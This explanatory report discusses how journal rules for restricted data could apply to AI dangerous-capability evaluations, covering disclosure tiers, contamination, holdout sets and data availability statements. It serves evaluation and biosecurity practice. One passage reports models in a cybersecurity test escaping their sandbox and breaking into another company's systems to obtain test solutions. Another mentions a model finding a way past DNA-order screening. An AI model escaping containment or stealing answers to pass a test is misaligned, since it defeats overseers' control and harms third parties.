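# Publishing AI safety evaluations whose data cannot be released: what journal rules for restricted data offer

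## What journals ask for when data cannot be open, and what AI capability tests produce

A data availability statement in a research paper states where the paper's data are, who may use them and on what conditions. Many scientific journals now require one from every author, including those who cannot release their data. Hospital patient records, or a map of where an endangered species survives, can support a sound finding and still be unsuitable for public release. These journals let authors publish such findings if they explain why the data are restricted and, where possible, provide a way for other researchers to apply for them.

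People who test artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities have much the same difficulty. They test whether an AI model (a trained system of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude) could give someone substantial help with a biological or cyber attack, and they often cannot publish their questions or the model's answers. Suppose a small non-profit writes 200 questions that ask an AI model to find the fault in a failed laboratory experiment. It uses 160 regularly and holds 40 back. The non-profit can announce a score, but whether anyone should believe it depends on what else the non-profit can show. Journals have dealt with that problem for more than a decade.

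### Why PLOS began to require the statement

PLOS, a non-profit publisher whose journals are free to read, asked authors to share data long before 2014. Authors who found it impractical to post their data could promise to supply them on reasonable request. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, tested whether authors kept this promise by requesting the data behind ten papers in two PLOS medical journals. They received one dataset. Four authors refused and still sent nothing after being reminded of the journal's rule. Three did not answer the first email, and two had moved and their listed addresses no longer worked. The sample is tiny, but if half of all PLOS authors honoured such requests, a result this bad would occur only about 1% of the time.

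Other requests for data succeeded somewhat more often, though most still failed. *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE* (Federer, 2022) cites studies in which authors supplied the data for between 10% and 44% of requests. In one of these studies, the success rate fell by 17% with each year after publication, as authors changed jobs or lost track of their files.

PLOS changed its data policy in March 2014. *Data Access for the Open Access Literature* (Bloom, Ganley and Winker, 2014), written by three PLOS editors, says that authors must make the data behind their findings available without restriction, "with rare exception", and submit a statement that the journal prints with the article. The rule covers a "minimal dataset", which means the data someone would need to reach and replicate the paper's conclusions, not everything the researchers collected. When researchers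 protested, PLOS (2014) answered that it expected the same kinds of data as before. What changed was that authors had to say where the data were when they submitted the paper, while editors and reviewers could still act on any problems. PLOS also told researchers who feared that rivals would profit from their work that the claim to exclusive use ends with publication. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* (Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2026), written by PLOS staff, describes the policy as the first mandatory one to cover so many disciplines at once.

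AI evaluators who cannot release their data would need the "rare exception", or restricted-access exception, which is a journal's permission to publish without open data. At PLOS, the author must explain the legal or ethical obstacle in the data availability statement and name a body to which other researchers can apply. Under the current policy, PLOS's *Data Availability*, an author may not be the only contact. The usual body is a data access committee, a group separate from the authors that decides on requests. *PLOS data policy*, an account for librarians, describes committee members who serve fixed terms and judge whether each proposed use is appropriate. An institution's committee outlasts any one researcher's job, which helps avoid dead email addresses like those of 2009. Where the data belong to a third party, the author must explain how others can get them by the same route the author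 took.

PLOS also rejects some reasons for withholding data, such as protecting a patent or a future paper. It will not consider a manuscript whose conclusions depend solely on proprietary data that the owner will not share, unless the authors add an analysis of public data that supports the same conclusions. This rule would be awkward for AI evaluators, because data from tests of a company's unreleased model are highly proprietary.

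The exception was used more often than its wording suggested. According to PLOS, about 20% of papers in PLOS ONE, its multidisciplinary journal, offered their data only on request in the policy's first years, because the data were sensitive or belonged to someone else.

### Springer Nature's ladder

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and the BMC journals, has weaker requirements for sharing data but equally strict ones for explaining its availability. Its *Research data policy* requires a data availability statement in every original article, whether or not the data can be public, and entitles peer reviewers to ask for the underlying data. It encourages but does not require researchers to deposit most kinds of data. The Springer page *Data Availability Statement* explains that the requirement adds no duty to share data and aims only to make its availability transparent.

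For data that cannot simply go online, the publisher's guidance page *Sensitive data* offers four options and tells authors to close the data fully only if no way of sharing them remains. From the most open to the least, they are:

1. An anonymised version. The authors remove or replace whatever identifies people and publish the rest.
2. A controlled-access repository, an archive that lists the dataset publicly but releases it only to approved applicants. The applicant may first have to sign a data use agreement, a contract that binds the user to stated purposes and safeguards, such as a promise not to work out who the participants were.
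3. A secure research environment (the guidance calls it a trusted research environment or data safe haven). Approved users analyse the data inside a controlled computer system and cannot take them away.
4. A public metadata record. The data stay closed, but a permanent entry in a repository describes what exists.

At the intermediate levels of access, an organisation called the custodian must store the restricted material and manage access to it. The custodian need not be the organisation that did the research.

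Removing sensitive details and publishing the rest works better for patient data than for test questions. A medical record without the patient's name still contains the blood pressure readings that a researcher needs, but removing the hazardous step from a troubleshooting question may leave no usable question. Evaluators will therefore need more restrictive forms of sharing more often than medical researchers do.

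### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give substantial help with serious harm. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the evaluator is the person or body that runs the test, whether inside or outside the developer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the evaluator has to ask what risk the model adds beyond the tools that a particular attacker already has. A high score on a hard biology exam is therefore not enough to establish that a model could give substantial help.

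SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested a new OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* illustrates what such outside tests involve. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries and also supplied a variant without trained refusals. The model outscored every PhD-level expert in the comparison on each of four sets of difficult biology questions. SecureBio then gave it longer tasks, such as writing code to run a laboratory robot. Finally, SecureBio's scientists questioned the variant without trained refusals at length and judged its replies.

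The unguarded variant matters because a model that declines to answer gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance. Elicitation includes careful prompting, giving the model tools, and fine-tuning (a short course of extra training).

Some evaluations also test people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half with AI models and the internet and the rest with the internet alone. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models date from mid-2025.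 Still, the result is a reason not to treat exam scores as evidence of laboratory skill.

### What the test leaves behind

After running its 200 questions, the non-profit has a score and the test items, each with an answer key or scoring guide. The items and their scoring can be complicated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own tests, describes a virology set in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the model's selection must match the key exactly. The developer used only the 107 text questions out of 279 because the others need images. A reader who did not know this could easily compare the developer's score with one from the full set.

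The non-profit also has its elicitation methods (the prompts, the tools, the settings, and perhaps a fine-tuned copy of the model). It has full transcripts of what it asked the model and what the model produced. If it put each question to the model ten times, it has 2,000 transcripts. It has used them to derive item-level scores, a table that shows how the model did on each question in each run. A reader with that table could recompute the average and see whether a few easy questions accounted for most of it.

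If human experts took the same test for comparison, the non-profit also holds data about them. Trials with volunteers produce far more data. Hong and colleagues, for example, recorded chat logs, internet use, laboratory notebooks and survey answers across 39 sessions.

The last details are which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and what standing instructions the developer had given it. The result means little without them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, discussed below under trade secrets, gives the example of a model that fails to answer a dangerous question. An evaluator who can read the standing instructions may be able to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had been instructed not to answer.

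### Why evaluators withhold it, and what journals accept

The most obvious reason to withhold data is that it could be misused. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. SecureBio asked the unguarded model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell DNA, and the model reliably found a known, though inconvenient, way past one of them. The transcripts contain that method. Prompts can also be hazardous, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

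BMC's *Sensitive data or data about human participants* and Springer Nature's *Data policy FAQs* both accept reasonable restrictions to protect biosafety, but neither defines the term. In laboratories, "biosafety" usually means protection against accidents, while "biosecurity" covers deliberate misuse, so an evaluator would have to rely on an editor to read "biosafety" broadly enough to include misuse. Cyber evaluators have no equivalent term to cite. Their best option is probably PLOS's category of "other sensitive data", which gives archaeological sites and endangered species as examples but is explicitly not limited to them.

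Contamination is a reason to withhold data even when releasing it would harm no one. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if the non-profit posts its questions and keys online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score will partly reflect memory. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, notes that contamination complicates any fixed bank of questions. To detect it, the non-profit uses a holdout set of 40 questions that it never shares outside the organisation. If these are as hard as the other 160 and a model gets 75% on the 160 but 50% on the 40, it has very likely seen the 160 before. The non-profit also has to keep answer keys from the model under test. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company,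 Hugging Face, where they obtained solutions to the test.

None of these publishers lists contamination among its accepted reasons for withholding data. This is unsurprising, since a table of blood pressure readings remains just as useful after many people have read it. An evaluator who wants to withhold data because of contamination will have to persuade the publisher to accept that reason.

All these publishers accept participants' privacy as a reason to restrict data. The volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues all came from the Boston area, and logs of a volunteer's searches and chat messages over months could identify that person even without a name. PLOS warns that details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. The paper's Data Availability section links to the trial's pre-registration and statistical analysis plan but does not mention the logs. An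 advisory board considered the ethical risks of publishing before it authorised the paper.

Journals differ on data withheld as trade secrets. BMC accepts restrictions on company data that authors used under licence, while PLOS, as above, will not take a paper that rests on such data alone if nobody else can get them. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public and private sources and text that other models generated. Developers may also withhold a model's standing instructions or the design of the software around it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels of disclosure to evaluators, depending on how a company weighs accurate testing against the security of its information. Proprietary restrictions are also fairly common in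 medicine. *Data sharing statements*, a study of clinical journals, found that of 49 authors who would share data only on conditions, 26 cited ethical or legal limits and 15 cited proprietary data or intellectual property.

Sometimes a contract or a government prevents an evaluator from releasing its data. A developer that lends an evaluator an unreleased model might forbid it to publish any transcripts. A state laboratory might build a hacking task around a real weakness in a military network. Springer Nature's guidance explicitly mentions "sensitive military or governmental data", and journals have long accepted papers whose data is restricted by licence. But a company that licenses, say, commercial data on gas production has no particular stake in the paper's findings, whereas a developer that writes an evaluator's contract does, because its own model is being tested. METR (2026), a research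 group that evaluates AI models, states that it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Results that no journal editor handles

METR's summary appeared in Anthropic's own report on the model, and most such results appear in developers' reports. In a model report, also called a system card or model card, a developer describes a model's tests and risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines it as public documentation of the developer's safety testing. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house. Developers also decide when to publish the details. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it told readers to expect further details of its testing in the system card at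 launch.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, observe that developers often write these documents in the style of preprints and technical reports but frequently leave out basic details of method. For hazardous details, their proposed reporting standard has the developer show the material to an independent party and publish that party's attestation, a signed statement that confirms it has seen the withheld material and reports what it found.

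A journal editor reads the data availability statement before a paper is published, and a reviewer can ask for the closed data. A developer can publish a model report without an editor's approval. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change in the grading of one test that the company had not yet made in the runs behind its published scores. To its credit, Anthropic recorded the mistake publicly, but readers had the wrong description until then. Outside reviewers generally see a report only after it is published. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the same report is, but it too was written after the report came out. An evaluator who wants to borrow the journals' rules has to find someone else who can see the closed data before publication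 and reject a weak reason for withholding them.

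## Sorting evaluation material into public, restricted and private

Whoever takes on the editor's job can judge a reason for secrecy only if the evaluator ties it to specific material. Nobody can check the claim that a whole test is too dangerous to publish, but if the evaluator says that 30 of the answer keys explain how to fix a dangerous procedure that has failed, a specialist can read those keys and check. The evaluator therefore has to decide for each component whether to make it public, restrict it to approved outsiders, or keep it private, so that only the evaluator and the few people who must act on it ever see it.

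Withholding a whole test because one part is hazardous hides a good deal that was never dangerous, though it is easier and probably feels safer. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, biological evaluations are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. An outline of the method rarely helps an attacker, and without one a reader cannot tell whether two scores mean the same thing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that more detail could also let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

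Much of an evaluation can be public even when its content is highly sensitive. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 prompts that measure whether models decline dangerous biology requests: 249 that a model should refuse for all ordinary users, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that it should always answer. The researchers supply the full set only on request, but they publish the counts, the grading method, the scores of 52 models and the kinds of label that each prompt carries. Without access to the full set, a reader can learn that models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts they should have refused, and that three of four models shifted by 12 points or more when retested some weeks later.

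### The developers' three tiers

The best-known scheme for sorting such material comes from the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information from a biological evaluation into 18 entries across three tiers:

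- **Public.** The research question, the scientific field, an outline of the method, the models tested, the background of any human participants, example tasks, the way the evaluator calculated the results, the main findings and the study's limitations. Methods and results for tests that are already public belong here in full.
- **Trusted networks.** Fully specified threat models (who might attack, and how), in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the enhancements that the evaluator made to the model. The recipients are government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators.
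- **Private.** Specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made it better at a biological test, and private datasets. These go only to parties that need them for a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency.

The Forum worries about attention hazards as well as information hazards. An attention hazard is publicity that alerts attackers to a possibility they had not considered, even if it contains no instructions. The Forum therefore recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

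Eight of the 18 entries can change tier depending on the results: the models tested, the example tasks, the analysis method, the main findings, the threat models, the detailed interpretation, the enhancements and the specific weaknesses. An evaluator would normally name the model but might leave the name out if the test exposed a weakness that attackers could exploit. Evaluators can share details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

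Some of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This asymmetry makes sense because a developer usually benefits from reporting that a dangerous ability is absent, so readers have reason to demand the evidence, and such a finding is less useful to an attacker. But the evaluator decides what to withhold after it has seen the results, when it may have other motives for withholding them. An omission can also reveal information, because readers will guess why one report leaves out the branch of biology that others usually name. An evaluator could avoid much of this by writing down, before it runs the test, which results would move which component to a more restricted tier.

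The experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their methods for elicitation, which the Forum calls model enhancement. Many wanted the methods published, but the Forum found too little consensus for that, so it placed them in the middle tier and recorded the disagreement in footnotes. A low score means little if nobody knows how hard the evaluator tried, but a method that draws out a model's best performance for a tester may do the same for an attacker. As a compromise, the Forum suggests describing the effort in general terms, such as how many hours the evaluator spent or that the model had tools. Hours are a weak substitute for the methods, since an evaluator can spend 100 hours using bad prompts.

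A log of what the evaluator tried is a more informative substitute. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators who refine their prompts to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The non-profit with the 200 questions could publish an entry such as "reworded the instructions to reduce refusals; the score rose by six points" and restrict the wording itself. Readers could then see whether the score was still rising when the non-profit stopped refining its prompts, which would be a fair sign that it stopped too early.

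The tiers reflect companies' thinking about what to disclose from tests of their own models, so other evaluators should be careful about copying them. Under the Forum's general rule, the non-profit's questions are a private dataset that only developers, evaluators and national security bodies should see. A footnote allows such datasets to be shared through trusted networks in some cases. But a university researcher who wants to check the non-profit's score still has no clear way to apply for access, and a journal would ask for that first. The Forum's publication list, which runs to July 2026, still describes the 2025 tiers as preliminary and shows no revision.

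### Sorting by who needs to know

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal innovation department ISED, starts from the opposite presumption. In ISED's 2026 guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute makes maximum transparency the default and asks evaluators to be deliberate about exceptions. The three exceptions are datasets with safety-critical contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test sets at risk of contamination. Evaluators can cite the third to journals, whose own lists of exceptions omit contamination.

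ISED sorts evaluation material by audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help with misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings so that they can fix weaknesses. ISED calls for evaluators to withhold hazardous test items and instead publish how they created and validated the dataset, along with metadata (facts about the items, such as their number, type, language and date). Evaluators can also add synthetic examples, which are invented questions that resemble the real ones without exposing anything sensitive.

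An evaluator also needs to name the recipients of each restricted component, because a single scale from open to closed specifies only the degree of secrecy. A developer should be among the first to hear that its model has a dangerous weakness, but it is a poor recipient for the answer keys because it trains the next model. SecureBio handles findings and answer keys separately. Even when it runs a private test on a developer's behalf, it does not give the company the solutions or other scoring information, and it shows its holdout tasks to nobody outside SecureBio. The Forum's private tier, by contrast, includes developers among the recipients of private datasets.

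Contamination also limits how much harmless material an evaluator can release. ISED warns that a developer could use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. A small holdout set would detect some of this contamination but not prevent it, so ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the test substantially reduces the risk. Evaluators still debate how large that proportion should be.

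### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biologists have a similar argument about data that could train dangerous AI models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels for such data. A companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, defines five levels by what an AI model could learn from the data:

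| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, persist or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
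| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, harmful or resistant to treatment and immunity | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural forms | Screening before access |

Evaluators can use the same criterion, which restricts data only when someone can argue that it would add to a dangerous ability, not merely because its subject sounds alarming. There is some evidence for that argument in biology, where two models whose developers left out certain viral data did worse on tasks about viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their upper levels depend on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does, beyond its genetic sequence, to make the most worrying predictions. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach proves general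 enough, a model could learn from the lightly controlled data at BDL-1 what the stricter levels are supposed to protect.

The levels do not transfer directly to evaluations because they cover newly created training data and are based on what a model could learn from a large collection. A set of 200 questions would teach a model little biology, but one answer key might be enough to help a person.

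A common objection to such tiers is that they could slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the coronavirus openly on January 10, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus binds to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. This was before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The *Science* paper recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but according to the blog post, such a panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew its scale, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

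The objection is stronger against the upper levels than the lower ones. Under the companion paper's definitions, the genome itself would probably have fallen under BDL-1, where logged access might have caused little delay. The binding studies would have needed approval at BDL-3 or above, where delay could have been serious. An evaluator faces a smaller version of this problem when a test exposes a grave weakness days before a model's release. It will have little time to debate who may know, so it should decide before testing starts who will receive urgent findings.

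### Where the comparison with patient data breaks down

Journals' rules for restricted data draw heavily on medicine, where removing names often solves most of the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two British systems for health records, SAIL and OpenSAFELY, that replace patients' identities with codes and keep the data useful. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the hazardous detail is often what the evaluator wants to measure. ISED accepts that an effective test may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or conducting cyberattacks.

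Suppose one of the non-profit's questions describes a failed step with a dangerous organism and asks what went wrong. If the non-profit deletes the organism's name, the question may have several right answers or none. If it substitutes a harmless organism, the question still works but tests ordinary laboratory skill. A model might answer the new question correctly and fail the original, perhaps because its developer removed material on dangerous organisms from the training data. It might also fail the new question and answer the original correctly. Evaluators call this issue construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

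Two virology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* differ in much this way. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test also covers methods and troubleshooting, but for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The developer reports the two tests separately and gives each test's general subject and number of questions. A good score on the first would be weak evidence about the score on the second.

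A harmless version can be valuable if the evaluator shows how well it substitutes for the real one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for evidence of the relationship whenever a test is only conceptually related to the ability of interest. The non-profit could write a harmless counterpart to each hazardous question, give both sets to a dozen models and publish how closely the two sets of scores correlate. It could then release the harmless set for anyone to run. This would serve much the same purpose as the public-data analysis that PLOS requires alongside closed proprietary data. The non-profit would eventually have to write new counterparts because of contamination.

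### The 200 questions, sorted

Suppose the non-profit asks two biosecurity specialists to decide which of its 160 regular questions are hazardous. They need a standard to apply, beyond their own unease. SecureBio, for example, decides what is hazardous by checking it against the prompts that models should refuse under BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. If the specialists mark 30 questions as hazardous and 130 as ordinary, the non-profit's 2,000 transcripts divide into 300 from the hazardous questions, 1,300 from the ordinary ones and 400 from the holdout set. In the table below, "restricted" means that outsiders can apply for access.

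| Component | Reason for restriction | Tier | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, model version, safeguards, number and general subject of questions | Usually none | Public | Not needed |
| Overall score, margin of error and limitations | Usually none | Public | Not needed |
| 130 ordinary questions and keys | Contamination | Restricted, but not to developers | Ten new examples that never count towards the score; an account of how experts wrote and checked the questions |
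| 30 hazardous questions and keys | Information hazard; contamination | Restricted to vetted specialists | Their number, the broad skill they test and the standard for calling them hazardous |
| 40 holdout questions, keys and transcripts | Contamination | Private | The holdout score beside the score on the other 160 |
| 1,300 transcripts from ordinary questions | Contamination, since they repeat the questions | Restricted, but not to developers | Refusal rate and common kinds of error |
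| 300 transcripts from hazardous questions | Information hazard | Restricted to vetted specialists | Refusal rate, if it does not point to a weakness |
| Item-level scores | Could show where the model is most dangerous or help a developer train for the test | Restricted, but not to developers | Averages for large groups of questions |
| Exact prompts and fine-tuning method | Information hazard | Restricted | Tools, hours of work and a log of changes with their effects |
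| Fine-tuned copy of the model | Information hazard; contract with the developer | Private | A statement that it exists and how its score differed |
| A working way past a safeguard | Information hazard | Private; the developer gets it at once | A statement that the non-profit found and reported a weakness, when this is safe |
| Human experts' individual answers | Privacy | Restricted | Number of experts, their qualifications and the range of their scores |
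| The developer's standing instructions to the model | Trade secret | Private | Whether they told the model to decline such questions |

Some of these choices are debatable. The non-profit could reasonably publish more of the ordinary questions if it planned to replace them every year. Withholding item-level scores from the public also prevents readers from checking the results behind the average. SecureBio nevertheless reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers cannot identify particular tasks and train for them. It also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers redact unfavourable results. The non-profit should make the same commitments beside its table, since readers cannot judge from a list of missing parts how much those parts matter.

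### Harmless parts that reveal the hazard together

An evaluator can classify every component sensibly and still reveal what it meant to protect, because a few facts about a test that are harmless separately may identify its dangerous part when combined. PLOS warns of the same risk with personal details in patient data.

Suppose the non-profit publishes a score of 75% on its 160 regular questions, or 120 correct answers. It also publishes the score for every topic except a hazardous one with ten questions. The combined score on the other 150 questions is 74%, or 111 correct answers. Anyone can subtract 111 from 120 and find that the model answered nine of the ten hazardous questions correctly. If the public description of the test also lists its topics, readers can work out which dangerous subject the model is good at, even though no single release contains that fact.

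Marshall and colleagues found that one theme in BioTIER accounted for a large share of the requests that even the most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The researchers published the finding but replaced the theme's name with a code, "for safety". Developers and other evaluators can still learn from the paper that nearly everyone's safeguards have a gap, without attackers learning from it where the gap is.

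ISED recommends carefully analyzing what people could infer from shared information before an evaluator releases the results of adversarial tests. For the non-profit, this means trying to reconstruct the restricted column from the whole public column and anything it has published before. To make this harder, it can merge small topics into larger ones or leave out totals that would let a reader find a restricted figure by subtraction. If question 57 has the same number in a public list of subjects and in a table of scores, a reader can easily match its subject to its score. Someone who did not write the questions should do this check, because the writers already know the answers and may not notice how little information a stranger would need to work them out.

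## Writing the data availability statement

Once the non-profit has sorted its material, it has to tell readers what it is withholding and how they can ask to see it. Journal authors do this in the data availability statement. An evaluator whose results appear in a developer's model report has no journal rules to follow, so the Medical Research Council's *Guidance for Data Access Statements* (2024) is a useful starting point. The council, which funds medical research in Britain, wrote it for publications not covered by the rules of a journal, institution or research community.

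The council asks authors for a short description of the data, a permanent link to the data or to a record of them, and an explanation of how to get access or why nobody can. It counts code, software, algorithms and workflows as data. The non-profit's statement would therefore have to cover its prompts and the scripts that graded the model's answers, as well as the questions and transcripts.

### What a reader needs to know

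Someone who wants to check a restricted result also needs to know who may apply for the data, whom to apply to, on what terms, how long a reply will take and what is public in the meantime. Together, the policies of PLOS and the council cover most of these points.

The council recommends listing each dataset separately in the same format, with its location and, if it is closed, the reason and a contact. The non-profit's sorting table has 13 components, and a single sentence about "the data" could not describe the different rules that apply to them. PLOS also bars the phrase "data not shown", which lets authors mention a result without giving evidence for it. An evaluator who writes only that a model "also did poorly in internal tests" does much the same.

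The reason for a restriction should be specific enough for a reader to disagree with it. PLOS tells authors to explain restrictions in detail, for example by saying that the data contain potentially identifying patient information. The Medical Research Council lists missing consent, data protection, legal obstacles and commercial contracts as common reasons. Policies can differ on whether a given reason is good enough. For example, the council considers it justifiable to restrict source code that the authors might patent, but PLOS rejects that reason.

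The council's examples also show how to define who may apply. A long-running health study in west London accepts requests from qualified researchers with training in confidentiality. The Lothian Birth Cohort, a Scottish study of ageing, publishes a dictionary of its variables and asks applicants to mark the ones they want. The non-profit could publish a similar index of its restricted files. An applicant checking the grading could then ask for the transcripts from 20 ordinary questions instead of all 1,300, and would probably get a quicker answer. The index would need the same check for accidental disclosure as everything else the non-profit publishes.

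Neither PLOS nor the council requires authors to give a reply time, but some do. The statement in *Semaglutide versus placebo in individuals with poor weight loss after bariatric surgery*, a clinical trial in a Nature Portfolio journal, sets a limit of two weeks for a first response and six months for a final one if the request needs further approval. Six months is a long wait in AI testing, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. But an applicant who knows the limit can plan around it, and can complain if it passes without a reply.

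PLOS has a rule for interview studies that suits AI transcripts well. Authors who cannot publish whole interviews should share the relevant excerpts. If even excerpts would break a promise to the participants, the authors should explain this and list what they can share. In the meantime, the non-profit could publish excerpts that show how the model made typical mistakes, provided the excerpts do not reveal the questions.

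### Why the author cannot be the only contact

PLOS does not allow an author to be the only contact for restricted data, so that people can still get access after the author has moved on. It prefers that authors put the data in a repository that can control access, with a committee as its second choice.

The Medical Research Council is less strict. It describes controlled-access data as data that only the research team can provide, and one of its examples directs readers to the corresponding author or a cancer registry. That is acceptable if the team will still exist in ten years, but a small evaluator might not last that long, and its staff may well take jobs at the companies whose models they tested.

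Another reason for an evaluator to follow the stricter rule is that the author may have an interest in the result. A developer that publishes a test of its own model is the author, and would be deciding whether outsiders may check its claims. PLOS's rule does not fully solve this problem. PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance* offers as a model the statement from a University of Oxford study carried out under an agreement with food retailers. A university committee decides on requests for the code, but outsiders can see the data only with the retailer's written consent. The retailer is not an author, so the arrangement complies with the rule. An AI developer could hold the same veto over an evaluator's transcripts. A statement should therefore disclose who can block a request, as well as who receives it.

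PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* is the journal policy closest to an AI evaluator's needs. For manuscripts submitted from 1 January 2026, it accepts "dual use concerns" as a possible reason to restrict code. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm, which describes an evaluator's problem much better than "biosafety", a reason other publishers accept.

PLOS Biology recommends that authors put such code in a repository with controlled access, such as Zenodo. If they cannot, they must name a third party to distribute it, such as an institutional access committee, and give full contact details. They must request the exemption at submission, and an editor must approve it. Editors and reviewers should still have the relevant code during review. If the code is central to the paper and the authors cannot share it, the journal may reject the paper.

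The policy also covers the opposite case, where the data are sensitive and the code is harmless. Authors should publish the code with simulated data to run it on. The non-profit could publish its scoring scripts with a table of invented scores. Readers could then check that the scripts average the scores correctly and handle refusals as described, though not that the real scores are right.

An evaluator can rely on this policy only to a limited extent, because it belongs to one biology journal and governs code that authors wrote themselves. The non-profit's scripts and the tools it gave the model clearly qualify. The non-profit's questions and transcripts are data, so they fall under PLOS's general data policy, which does not mention dual use. A prompt could arguably count as either code or data.

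### How often "available on request" is true

The easiest statement to write is that the data are available from the corresponding author on reasonable request. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, a survey of dentistry papers, found this statement in 346 of the 434 papers (79.7%) whose journals required one. Only 27 papers linked to a repository. Nature journals accept similar wording. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) describes a randomised trial of data requests that drew on 16,000 articles, published in four Nature Portfolio journals between 2022 and 2024, whose statements included "upon request".

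For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) examined every article that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019 and contacted the 1,792 authors who had written that they would share their data. Of these, 254 replied and 122 supplied the data (6.8% of those contacted). The researchers concluded that authors who said they would share their data were no more likely to do so than authors who wrote no statement.

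The same comparison gave a similar result in more prestigious journals. In *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021) examined 875 papers published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2000 and 2019 across nine fields. They wrote to the 310 authors whose papers lacked the most important data, sent two reminders and waited 60 days. They obtained data in 39.4% of cases, were refused in 19.4% and got no reply in 41.3%. Authors who had promised data on request supplied them 42.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for authors who had made no such promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

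Tedersoo and colleagues asked authors who declined to share data for their reasons. About 29% had no time to look for the data, 28% had lost them and 23% cited privacy or the law. An archive with its own staff could largely prevent the first two problems, which account for more than half of the refusals.

More recent studies have found success rates from very low to about half:

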